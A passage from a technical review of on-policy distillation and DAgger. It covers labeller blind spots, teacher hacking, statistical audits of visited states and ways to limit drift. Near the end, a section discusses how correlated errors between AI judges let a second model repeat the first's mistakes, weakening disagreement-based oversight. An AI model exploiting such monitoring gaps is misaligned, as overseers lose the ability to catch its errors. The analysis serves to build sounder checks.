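With two tokens, a uniform labeller gives each a probability of 50%. If the learner gives them 90% and 10%, their advantages are −0.59 and +1.61, so training lowers the first probability and raises the second until both reach 50%. The proof sketch uses a per-token quantity with the opposite sign, $1+\log\pi_S+\log|\mathcal V|$, which gradient descent reduces. The sketch is correct that descent lowers the probability of tokens for which this quantity is positive, but its conclusion that training reinforces those tokens contradicts this.

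The proof also has a problem in an earlier step, where the paper extends the result from uniform labellers to nearly uniform ones by assuming that no token has a probability below $1/|\mathcal V|$. Probabilities add up to one, so only an exactly uniform distribution satisfies this assumption. Real labellers can be unsure which of several sensible tokens to choose and still reject a nonsensical one, as in the ten-token example.

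The proof also assumes each token that differs from the labeller's preferred one increases the drift. But a synonym may not increase it, and the learners in *SOD* sometimes moved back towards the labeller after a mistake.

Part of the argument still holds. A uniform labeller gives no information about which token is better, and the measured fall in completion accuracy doesn't depend on the proof. A feedback loop could also still arise in a different way. Flatter labels give unlikely tokens more probability, so a learner trained on them might make mistakes more often and reach stranger text, where the labels are even flatter.

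That loop would be distinguishable because the learner's entropy would rise rather than fall. At any given prefix, the flattening would also stop once the learner was as uncertain as the labeller. And it can't explain repetition loops, where the labeller tends to be confident.

### Training on problems the learner often fails

If labels are worse after mistakes, a learner trained mainly on its own failures should benefit less than one trained on a normal mix of problems. *Correcting or Continuing?* tests this with Qwen3-1.7B as the learner and, in most runs, Qwen3-4B as a frozen labeller. From 8,000 mathematics problems, the team selected 1,034 that the learner solved at most 75% of the time and used 904 of them for training.

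The learner had room to improve on such problems. In a separate sample of 800, it solved 684 every time. On the other 116, adding a worked solution to its input raised its accuracy by 26.9 percentage points.

Distillation didn't produce that improvement. The team compared five configurations on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Some updated all the learner's weights, while others trained only a soft prefix, a set of numerical vectors placed before the prompt. Accuracy fell in all five, even though the KL between learner and labeller on the learner's own text kept decreasing during training. The inequality $|E-\eta|\le\varepsilon$ allows this when $\eta$ is high.

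After three configurations from a second codebase were added to the original five, all eight showed declines. If increases and declines were equally likely, the chance of eight results in the same direction would be $2\times(1/2)^8=0.0078$. But two of the three additions weren't distillation: one used a reward for correct answers and had no labeller, and the other imitated reference solutions. The six that learned from a labeller give $p=0.031$, and the original five alone give $p=0.063$.

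All these tests treat the configurations as independent, although they share a learner, and the original five also share 30 test problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The untrained learner scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations, and three training seeds of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. When the team tested two fully fine-tuned learners on AIME 2025, each solved one more problem than the untrained learner. The results are fair evidence that this training didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

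To check for a fault in the training code, the team ran one of the same pipelines on an easier task, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After training with a 1.5-billion-parameter labeller, a 0.5-billion-parameter learner's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test problems ($p<0.001$), so the pipeline can work.

The paper concludes that distillation works when most of the learner's prefixes are correct and can reinforce errors when most aren't. The successful run doesn't fully fit this conclusion. Its learner improved even though it initially failed more than half of the test problems, so many of its training responses were probably wrong too. And the hard set included problems that the learner solved up to 75% of the time.

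The configuration that imitated reference solutions also fits the explanation poorly. It trained on correct text, so there were no wrong prefixes for a labeller to continue, but accuracy still fell by 11.7 points in a single run. Something else about training on this small, difficult set may have hurt the learner. The successful run also used a different model family, easier problems and a shorter response limit, any of which could explain its better result.

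## Evidence that labelling the learner's own states helps anyway

Despite these failures, labels on the learner's own states clearly helped in other experiments. One of the best controlled comes from *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm pushes objects around a crowded table until its gripper can reach a target object. The labeller, trained by reinforcement learning, receives the exact position of all eleven objects, while the learner has only a camera view that the arm often blocks. At each step the learner chooses one of 16 pushing motions. The labeller gives a probability for each motion, and the learner is trained to match those probabilities using forward KL.

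A learner cloned from the labeller's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes. Three rounds of DAgger raised this to 87.1%, then 89.0%, then 90.7%, while the labeller succeeded in 96.7%. Each round also added labels, so the team ran two comparisons with equal numbers of labels.

| States that received labels | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
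| Labeller's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Labeller's runs, then three DAgger rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labels on the learner's states helped more than did four times as many labels on the labeller's states. Most of the gain came in the first round. The second and third rounds added 2.0 and 1.7 points, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Errors showed no sign of compounding, although three rounds would be too few to reveal a slow build-up.

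The mix of failures did change. The cloned learner pushed an object out of the workspace in 15.3% of scenes and ran out of steps or travel distance in 18.0%. After three rounds, those figures were 7.2% and 2.1%. Workspace exits rose from 46% to 77% of all failures, even though they happened about half as often. The labeller itself failed in 3.3% of scenes, and all of those failures were workspace exits.

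This resembles the three-state chain, where the learner recovers from the mistakes that the labeller can correct and is left with the others. But an exit immediately counts as a failure, while the robot can make up for a wasted push, so exits might account for most failures even with perfect labels. Either way, the overall failure rate fell by almost three-quarters.

Nobody checked the labels against a reference expert's, so $\eta$ is unknown. The training loss does leave out unusable states (padding, final observations, invalid states and states where the target is already within reach), but this doesn't show whether the remaining labels are correct.

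The simulated success rates have a related weakness, because the same neural network, which predicts whether the gripper can grasp the target, supplied most of the labeller's reward and determined whether a test run had succeeded. If the network was overconfident about some arrangement of objects, the labeller would have steered towards it and the simulation would have counted the result as a success. Trials on a real robot partly address this, because they required it to grasp and lift the target. The learner succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and the labeller in 38. The team didn't try the cloned learner on the real robot, so the evidence that DAgger made the difference comes only from simulation.

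### Teacher hacking

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses three language models, one of which, the oracle, serves as the reference expert. The oracle has 3 billion parameters, and its output counts as correct by definition. The labeller is a smaller model trained on a limited set of the oracle's responses, so it copies the oracle imperfectly. The learner starts with the same kind of training and then learns only from the labeller. In the main experiment, on summarising news articles, the labeller had 800 million parameters and the learner had 250 million. The team also tested English-to-German translation and instruction following.

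Teacher hacking occurs when a learner's distance to the labeller falls during training while its distance to the oracle rises. Both distances are measured on prompts kept out of training. In ordinary overfitting, the learner would stop getting closer to the labeller on these prompts.

Hacking appeared when the learner made 50 passes over a fixed set of responses written by the labeller. The learner's distance to the oracle fell and then rose, while it kept moving closer to the labeller. When the labeller or the learner wrote new responses for every batch, both distances kept falling. The contrast held for all three tasks and for forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetric measure.

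This is nearly the opposite of what the drift argument implies. The learner picked up the labeller's errors when it trained on a fixed dataset, where it can't influence which states appear. Fresh text from the labeller was as effective at preventing hacking as the learner's own text, so the benefit seems to come from new data rather than from visiting the learner's states. Hacking also took many passes over the same data, and one to three passes caused no harm.

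Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the data. To test this, they kept the number of responses constant but drew them from a half or a fifth as many prompts. The learner's distance to the labeller barely changed, while its distance to the oracle got worse. The effect was clear in summarization and instruction following but almost absent in translation. Using fresh text from the learner in 10% of batches stopped the distance to the oracle from rising, and using it in 50% prevented hacking completely.

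Hacking was harder to distinguish from overfitting with a 77-million-parameter learner. With a 250-million-parameter labeller, the learner's distance from the labeller only levelled off. The team counts this as hacking, though it doesn't strictly meet the definition. With the 800-million-parameter labeller, the distance rose slightly, and the team calls the result overfitting.

They also propose a warning sign of hacking that doesn't need an oracle. With fresh data, the distance to the labeller followed a polynomial law, shrinking in proportion to a power of the training time. If the power were −1/2, for example, four times as much training would halve the distance. Such a law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the runs on fixed data departed from that line when hacking began.

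### What an average distance can hide

The distance to the oracle is an average, so it could fall while visits to a small blind spot increase. This can happen most easily with forward KL, the measure in the main experiment, because it averages over text that the oracle writes. Suppose a learner writes exactly like the oracle in 95% of its responses, and in the other 5% writes nonsense that the oracle would never produce. Its forward KL over a whole response is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05, however bad the nonsense is. A learner that never writes nonsense but has a harmless forward KL of 0.001 at each of 100 tokens would score 0.1 and appear about twice as far from the oracle.

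Reverse KL averages over the learner's own text, so it would usually penalise the nonsense heavily. The runs with reverse KL and fresh data also moved steadily closer to the oracle, which makes a large hidden blind spot unlikely. A small one could still grow while the average gap to the oracle shrinks. Suppose the gap averages 2 per token inside a blind spot and 0.10 elsewhere. If training halves the gap elsewhere but doubles the blind spot's share of visits from 1% to 2%, the average falls from 0.119 to 0.089 while $\eta$ doubles. The oracle is itself a language model, so if it continues strange text badly, its continuation still counts as correct in the experiment.

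Piskorz and colleagues tested whether the learner's own states matter by changing who wrote the text while keeping the rest of the training the same. The best settings averaged 72% across three reasoning tasks with the learner's text and 73% with the labeller's. The learner's text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage didn't reliably persist after reinforcement learning. The 21-point gain in the robot study therefore doesn't carry over to language models in general. This may be because the robot's learner couldn't see everything the labeller could, so it was bound to make mistakes and needed practice recovering from them.

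### When people provide the labels

In an early comparison with human labellers, DAgger did worse than training on demonstrations alone. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten students to teach a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first steered the robot through the task 20 times with a game controller. For one policy, they then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to show what it should have done. The policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and the one trained with corrections about 40%.

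The team didn't directly measure whether people mislabel unfamiliar states. They asked five participants to steer the robot and then label those same runs, trying to reproduce their own controls. The correlation between the labels and the original controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. The participants had just steered the robot through these states, so the errors reflect the difficulty of labelling a video afterwards. Nobody tested whether the labels were worse on the robot's failures.

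Laskey and colleagues also suggest that the corrections were harder to learn. On held-out labels, the error in arm extension averaged 3.4 mm for policies trained on corrections and 2.1 mm for the others. They call the difference significant, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two groups as independent.

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) did compare people's corrections with a reference. Thirty-four people corrected the steering in twelve recorded drives made to resemble a learner's, and a path planner supplied the correct steering. A model that learned each person's style of correction improved the labels by 63%, so much of the human error was systematic. An automated labeller doesn't have to work from a video with a mouse, so neither human study is strong evidence about planners or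 teacher models.

When Laskey's team used a computed labeller that was always right, DAgger's disadvantage disappeared. In 100 random grid worlds, DAgger did better than the other method when the learner was too simple to represent the labeller's policy, and the two did equally well when the learner was a deep decision tree.

They also prove that DAgger can get stuck on a poor policy even when every label is correct. In their example, the learner faces three forks in a row and must either always turn left or always turn right. Left is correct at the first fork. At the other two, the correct turn is whichever one the learner took at the first. A learner that always turns right receives the labels left, right and right. Most of them are "right", so retraining never changes it.

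This failure happens only if the learner starts out wrong. In the example, an attempted left turn at the first fork goes right by chance one time in four, and the failure requires more than three-quarters of the initial demonstrations to go right. The probability of that is 25% with one demonstration and 0.4% with four. Since $\eta$ is zero throughout, the failure comes from the learner's limits, not from a blind spot.

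### What differs between the runs that improved and those that collapsed

The most visible difference between the two runs by Cui and colleagues is starting accuracy, which was close to zero for the learner that collapsed. But a weak start doesn't always lead to failure. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four models learned an artificial skill from labels on their own text, and the share of exactly correct responses rose from near zero to above 95%. A capable learner can also get worse, as in *Correcting or Continuing?*.

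The choice of loss affects how fragile training is, but it doesn't determine the outcome. Cui's successful and collapsed runs both used reverse KL. In the comparison by Piskorz and colleagues, forward KL reached 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and depended much more on the learning rate. The robot study used forward KL.

Some of the instability may come from training on the learner's own text, regardless of how it is labelled. *LastOPD* (2026) trained a learner by reinforcement learning without a labeller. The learner's accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 41.1% after ten steps and then fell to 20.8%. In the same study, every distillation run with token-level labels ended above its starting accuracy.

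The evidence on trajectory length is mixed. The robot's successful runs averaged about 15 pushes, while the collapsed language model wrote thousands of tokens. But Cui's successful run had twice the length limit of the collapsed one. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), learners trained on a single problem stayed stable over long training. Those allowed to write up to 7,168 tokens in training also stayed closer to the labeller late in their answers than those with shorter limits, although this doesn't show that the labels were right.

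In theory, long responses can cause trouble when a learner trains towards two labellers at once. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which one labeller has 90% of the weight and is more likely to begin with token *a* than *b*. Its text after *a* is almost fixed, and its text after *b* is random. The second labeller chooses every token at random. The best policy under reverse KL multiplies the labellers' probabilities for a whole response, each raised to the power of its weight. Every further token then multiplies the odds of *a* by about $2^{-0.1}$, a 7% reduction. If the first labeller gives *a* a probability of 90%, the combined target switches to *b* once responses reach about 30 tokens.

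There is more direct evidence that the labeller can recover from the learner's mistakes. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) had a labeller, Qwen3-4B, finish its learner's partial answers. The labeller was 48.5 points more accurate than the learner when both started from the problem, but only 9.9 points more accurate when it took over after 90% of the learner's answer.

Some of this decline is unavoidable, as in the earlier handover tests. But after extra training on the learner's partial answers, the same labeller was 35.2 points ahead at the same depth, so most of the decline was avoidable. Distilling from the retrained labeller also produced a better learner, even though the labeller was less accurate on its own than before. The retraining may also have changed other things, such as how closely the labeller's style matched the learner's.

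Other labellers recover well without such training. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a labeller averaged 57.8% over eight benchmarks when it started from the problem and 53.7% when it took over after 20% to 80% of the learner's answer. Boyalakuntla and colleagues didn't run this test on their robot, but labelling the learner's states raised its success by 21 points, which could hardly have happened if most of the labels had been wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested the driving planner in much worse situations, just before crashes.

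## How to detect drift toward a labeller's blind spots

The metrics that a training run produces by default compare the learner with its labeller, so they improve when the learner copies a wrong label. In the three-state chain, the imitation loss fell from 26.0% to 2.0% while $\eta$ rose from 2.9% to 16.4%. The convergence law that Tiapkin and colleagues propose as a warning sign has the same limitation, because it tracks only the learner's distance from the labeller.

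An average can also hide a change that depends on very few tokens. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to decide when to call an external tool and when to answer directly, using one labeller for examples that needed a tool and another for those that needed a direct answer. Accuracy on the decision rose from 80.7% to 88.6%, but the share of direct-answer examples where the model called a tool anyway nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 14.2%. The training loss did not show this increase. Neither labeller clearly dominated in the average over whole responses, but the 1% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 41% of the total divergence.

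This happened because each labeller returned only its 32 most likely tokens, to save computation. For the direct-answer labeller, these tokens held 99.99% of the probability, but they included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of prompts. The loss ignored every token outside the list, so nothing directly lowered the learner's probability of opening a call. When the team added that token back to the list at every position, unwanted calls fell to 3.7%, although the model also made fewer of the calls it should have made. This wasn't a blind spot as defined here, because the labeller was right, but its correction never reached the learner and the team couldn't have detected that from the loss.

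A behavioural check limited to the first token would have failed too. When Shen and colleagues restored the token only at the first position, the error rate on first tokens fell from 14.5% to 3.4%, but the rate of unwanted calls over the whole response fell only from 14.2% to 13.5%, because the model made them later.

### Auditing the visited states

The direct test is to estimate $\eta$ in every round from an audit sample, a random sample of visited states that the reference expert checks:

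1. The current learner acts alone on tasks from the same source as in earlier rounds.
2. A program draws states at random from those runs, before any filter removes crashes or truncated responses.
3. The program records the labeller's most probable action in each state and the action the learner took.
4. The reference expert accepts or rejects both actions, without knowing which is which.

The share of labels the expert rejects estimates $\eta$. If the labeller and the expert's standard stay fixed, a given state gets the same verdict in every round, so a real rise in $\eta$ can come only from a change in which states the learner visits. The states checked in each round must come from that round's new runs, not from the aggregated dataset.

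Having the expert check the learner's action as well as the labeller's helps to distinguish a blind spot from a failure to learn. In a blind spot, the two actions match and the expert rejects both, whereas in a failure to learn the expert rejects only the learner's.

To compare two rounds with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each round needs about

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

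independent states. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Separating 2.9% from 16.4% takes about 70 states a round by this formula, but it is unreliable when it predicts only two errors in the first sample. With 200 states a round, the expert should find about 6 wrong labels and then about 33, and the chance of detecting the rise is above 99%.

Small rises take many more states to detect. Separating 2.9% from 3.8% takes about 6,300 states a round. With only 200, $\eta$ would have to rise from 2.9% to nearly 10% for the test to detect it four times in five. Compounding can be even harder to detect. In the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.5, $\eta$ went from 3% to 3.5% to 3.75%, and separating the last two values takes about 88,000 states a round. An audit of ordinary size can therefore reveal a large concentration but can't rule out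 slow compounding.

These numbers assume independent states, but neighbouring states in a run are strongly dependent. A learner that enters a blind spot may stay there for 100 steps. If the audit takes $m$ states from each run and the verdicts within a run have correlation $\rho$, it needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many states. With 20 states from each of ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 verdicts give about as much information as 19 independent ones.

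Taking one state from each of 200 runs avoids this problem. But if the runs differ in length, picking them with equal probability gives too little weight to states in long runs, where looping text accumulates. Picking runs with probability proportional to their length corrects for this.

### Stratified sampling and states the expert can't judge

Most visited states are routine, so a simple random sample uses up much of the expert's time on them. Stratified sampling divides the states into groups, samples each group separately and combines the results:

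$$\hat\eta=\sum_h W_h\,\hat\eta_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the share of visits in group $h$ and $\hat\eta_h$ is the share of wrong labels in that group's sample. The audit can then take more states from the groups where errors are likely without biasing the total.

If a program can tell whether a state is off track, fewer than 800 off-track states a round would be enough to separate 2.9% from 3.8% in the three-state chain. A few dozen a round would be enough to detect the change in the blind spot's share of off-track visits, which rose from 10% to 67% in that comparison.

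The saving on total $\eta$ assumes that the on-track labels are all correct. If the expert finds no errors in 300 on-track states, the error rate there could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which is more than the 0.9-point difference the audit is meant to detect. The expert therefore needs to check some states in every group, even those that look safe.

Sometimes no reference expert can judge the states that the learner reaches. A mathematician may have no view on the right next word after a page of nonsense. Dropping such states biases the estimate downwards if the labels are worst there. If the expert can judge a share $c$ of the sample and rejects a share $r$ of those labels, then, apart from sampling error,

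$$cr\le\eta\le cr+(1-c).$$

With $c=90\%$ and $r=3\%$, $\eta$ lies between 2.7% and 12.7%. If $c$ falls to 80% in the next round while $r$ stays at 3%, the range becomes 2.4% to 22.4%. The ranges overlap, so we can't conclude that $\eta$ rose. But the share of states the expert can't judge has doubled from 10% to 20%, which is evidence that the learner is visiting different states.

Outcomes can partly replace the expert, as in the handover test and the collision check by Zhong and colleagues, but outcomes don't show which label was wrong.

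### Comparing learners on the same old prefixes

Average error or disagreement can change because the learner behaves differently in the same states or because it visits different states. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) separates these causes by saving prefixes from earlier versions of the learner and scoring every version on the same set. The learner was Qwen3-0.6B, and the labeller was a fixed 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Three versions of the learner (untrained, after 20 updates and after 40) each wrote eight responses to each of 48 problems. The team sampled 32 positions from each response, which gave 12,288 prefixes per version. The table gives the average reverse KL between learner and labeller.

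| Learner being scored | Prefixes from the untrained learner | Prefixes from update 20 | Prefixes from update 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.774 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| After 20 updates | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.523 |
| After 40 updates | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.427 |

Each column holds the states fixed, so a fall down a column is a change in predictions. Each row holds the learner fixed, so a difference along a row comes from the states. If $K_{i,j}$ is the entry for learner $i$ on prefixes from learner $j$, the total fall between versions $a$ and $b$ splits into

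$$K_{a,a}-K_{b,b}=(K_{a,a}-K_{b,a})+(K_{b,a}-K_{b,b}).$$

Over the first 20 updates, the KL on the learner's own text fell by 0.269. Better predictions on old prefixes account for 0.226 of that, and the change of prefixes accounts for 0.043. Over the next 20, the KL fell by 0.078. Better predictions lowered it by 0.096, but the learner moved to prefixes where it disagreed with the labeller slightly more, which raised it by 0.018. The overall curve doesn't show this reversal because it fell throughout.

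The split depends on whether we change the prefixes or the predictions first. If we start from the untrained learner and change its prefixes first, we use the same table to attribute 0.150 of the first fall to the prefixes and 0.119 to the predictions. For the second interval, both orders give the same answer.

*Teaching a Moving Student* also reports that 99.15% of the non-empty prefixes from the untrained learner were less likely after 40 updates. This does not by itself show a large change in visits, because some fall is unavoidable. Text sampled from one model has, on average, a higher log-probability under that model than under any other. The learner may also reach equivalent states in different words, so measuring concentration requires counting visits to a kind of state, such as a repetition loop or an abandoned calculation, rather than to an exact string.

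These figures measure disagreement with the labeller, so they concern imitation loss, not $\eta$. The same method works for $\eta$ if a reference expert judges the labeller's outputs. When the labeller is fixed, the expert's verdicts on old prefixes don't change, so the first term is zero and any change in $\eta$ comes from which prefixes the learner visits. Rechecking an old set of prefixes is therefore a useful control, because a change in its error rate means that the labeller or the expert's standard has changed.

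Both terms affect the learner's true error. In the three-state chain, training lowered the true error from 28.6% to 18.0%. On the old states alone, it would have fallen to 6.8%, so the change in visits added 11.2 points. A team that saw only the overall improvement would miss that increase.

### Signals from the labeller's probabilities

Expert checks are expensive, so it would help to detect bad labels from the labeller's own output. *ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals for this. The first is the branching factor, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the labeller's next-token distribution. It is roughly the number of tokens the labeller is choosing between. Four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4, while a 99% to 1% split between two tokens gives 1.06.

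The second is top-$k$ survival. If $r_{i,t}$ is the labeller's rank for the token that the learner wrote at position $t$ of response $i$, then the survival at position $T$ over $N$ responses is

$$S_T^{(k)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[r_{i,t}\le k\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\big].$$

Survival is the share of responses in which the learner has so far chosen only from the labeller's $k$ most probable tokens. Over 2,048 responses, Liang and colleagues found that the branching factor rose at later positions and that survival collapsed quickly. They conclude that late labels are less reliable.

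The survival curve is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because survival can only fall, even if the learner recovers. If every token has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the top $k$, survival is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.7% after 5,000, although the learner has moved no further from the labeller. A better signal is the rejection rate at each position, compared between rounds on the same problems.

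Neither signal uses a correct answer, and both miss confident errors. In a repetition loop where the labeller confidently agrees with the learner, the branching factor is close to 1 and the labeller ranks the learner's choice first, so both signals take their most reassuring values inside the blind spot. A planner that outputs one action always has a branching factor of 1, even when that action leads into a wall.

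The signals can detect a learner moving into text that is unlikely or ambiguous for the labeller. This may happen on the way to a blind spot, so a sudden change is a good reason to send more of those states to the expert, though a steady signal doesn't justify sending fewer.

### Predicting where an expert would disagree

A classifier can instead learn from the expert's past labels to predict where the expert would disagree with a weak labeller that is always available. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) adds this "difference classifier" to DAgger, building on an idea from Zhang and Chaudhuri's 2015 work on weak and strong labellers. The algorithm first favours states where the learner is unsure. Among those, it asks the expert for a label where the classifier predicts disagreement and otherwise usually accepts the weak label.

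The experiments tested this on three word-labelling tasks: finding names, finding key phrases in scientific text, and marking parts of speech in Greek. For names, the automated labeller matched words against a list. When it marked a name, it was right 88% of the time, but it found only 27% of the names. The experiments used the correct labels to simulate the expert.

The classifier gets one-sided feedback. If it wrongly predicts that the labeller and the expert agree, the algorithm accepts the automated label without asking the expert, and the mistake goes undetected. Brantley and colleagues therefore use a method called apple tasting, which sometimes consults the expert even when the classifier predicts agreement. In its basic form, the method does so with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$, where $m$ is the number of mistakes found so far and $t$ the number of checks. After 3 mistakes in 400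 checks, the probability is 10%.

Without these extra checks, the learner improved faster at first on names and key phrases but finished with substantially lower performance, as we would expect if systematic errors had entered the training data unnoticed. Even with the checks, the full method didn't quite match a version without the classifier on names. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the classifier became overconfident about words that the automated labeller had marked as ordinary.

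The preference for uncertain states also makes drift harder to detect, as it did in the algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, because a learner that has copied a wrong label is confident about it. In the final settings of Brantley and colleagues, the chance of collecting any label falls to 10% when the scores of the learner's top two actions differ by 4.5. A classifier can also miss a blind spot that the learner first reaches in a later round, because the classifier's training data contained nothing similar. The word-labelling tasks hardly test this, since the learner's mistakes change only the previous label in the state and never the sentence.

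The classifier is still useful if a random audit corrects it. Suppose it flags 5% of all visited states as probable labeller errors. The expert then checks a separate random sample of 200 states and finds 4 wrong labels that the classifier missed and 1 correct label that it flagged. The corrected estimate of $\eta$ is $5\%+2\%-0.5\%=6.5\%$. The correction removes the classifier's bias even if the classifier is poor, and if it is good, the estimate varies less than one from the 200 verdicts alone.

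### Using a second automated labeller as a check

Another cheap option is to ask a different model and count disagreements. This works well if the two models make independent mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far that is from true using multiple-choice questions. Their metric, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

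Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two models with the same accuracies whose mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree 65.3% of the time, and the second model would repeat only about 7% of the first one's errors. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree 84% of the time and $\kappa_p$ is 0.54. The second model then repeats 45% of the first one's errors, and a check based on disagreement would miss all of these repeated errors.

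The 60% figure is realistic for some tests. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that $\kappa_p$ increased with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. A more capable second labeller may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them with the first.

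Choosing a model from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two responses was better, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture. Choosing a different type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models doing grading tasks repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors, which uncertainty signals also miss.

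However, a second labeller could catch many errors in settings where labellers make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined three leading models that checked whether AI agents had met written criteria. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. One model was strict and tended to treat optional conditions as requirements.

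None of these studies used prefixes from a learner in training, whose unfamiliar text could mislead both labellers at once. Cui and colleagues saw similar collapses with three labellers from the Qwen3 family, so a second labeller from that family might well have approved the same looping text. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Distillation makes the learner more like its labeller, so a checker that resembles the labeller could become more lenient as training proceeds.

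Disagreement between two labellers is a good reason to send a state to the reference expert, but the labellers can also agree on a wrong label. The audit therefore still has to sample states where they agree. The expert's verdicts on those states also measure how often the two labellers share an error on the states the learner visits.

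## Ways to limit the drift and what they cost

An audit measures the labeller's error rate on one set of visits, but the learner then changes and visits other states. Two inequalities limit how far $\eta$ can rise in the meantime, as long as the labeller stays fixed. Let $\mu$ be the audited distribution and $\eta(\mu)$ the error rate found there. If the later learner $\pi$ visits no state more than $C$ times as often as $\mu$ does, then

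$$\eta(\pi)\le C\,\eta(\mu),$$

because the blind spots together can't gain more than a factor of $C$ either. With an audited rate of 1% and $C=20$, $\eta$ is at most 20%. The other inequality uses the total variation distance $\delta$, which for visits is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any set of states. The blind spots are one such set, so

$$\eta(\pi)\le\eta(\mu)+\delta.$$

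With $\delta=5\%$, $\eta$ is at most 6%.

Each bound can be useful where the other is not. If the learner reaches even one state that never occurs under $\mu$, $C$ is infinite and the first bound is useless. If such states make up 3% of its visits and the rest are distributed as under $\mu$, $\delta$ is 3% and the second bound still keeps $\eta$ at or below 4%. When $C=20$, $\delta$ can be as high as 95%, which makes the second bound almost worthless, but the first still keeps $\eta$ at or below 0.2% if the audited rate is 0.01%.

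Neither helps much with long text. Suppose a new learner gives every token at most 1.01 times the probability that the audited learner gave it. The ratio for the whole text can then reach about 20 after 300 tokens and just over 100 after 463, at which point an audited rate of 1% gives a bound of 100%. The largest per-token ratio may also occur at a prefix that no sample contains.

A mixed version of the bound is easier to estimate. If the ratio stays below $C$ on all but a share $\delta'$ of the learner's visits, $\eta$ is at most $C\eta(\mu)+\delta'$. An engineer can sample prefixes from the new learner and compare the probabilities that the new and old learners give them. In long responses, though, the ratio may exceed any useful $C$ on most prefixes, so the evidence for a particular method comes mainly from experiments.

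### Sharing control

DAgger's original safeguard lets the labeller take a randomly chosen share of the steps. If the labeller takes half the steps in the three-state chain, the learner enters the blind spot half as often. But the labeller's action there is "stay", so the learner also leaves half as often. In long runs the blind spot still gets about 16.5% of visits, almost exactly as before. In 100-step runs that start on track, its share falls from 6.8% to 4.1%, but this protection ends once the learner takes every step itself.

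*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) replaced the random switch with a human decision. The learner drives until a person judges the car unsafe, takes the wheel and steers it back to safety. Only the person's recovery driving goes into the training data. This can work even in states that an automated labeller wrongly rates as safe, because a person decides when to intervene. A planner that controlled its own takeovers would leave the learner driving in those states.

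The task was to weave between parked cars. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels, and the interactive methods collected at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated learner had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's learner had one collision and one road departure, and cloning with extra demonstrations had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the vehicle tests were too short for firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the person controlled fewer steps. The researchers suspect that the person's labels got worse but did not measure this.

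The main drawback is that this method needs constant attention from someone who can recognise danger quickly. The team also computed a warning threshold from the learner's "doubt" (the disagreement within an ensemble of networks) at the moments when the person took over. Test runs that started above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. Like other uncertainty signals, doubt can still miss a blind spot.

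### Stopping responses early

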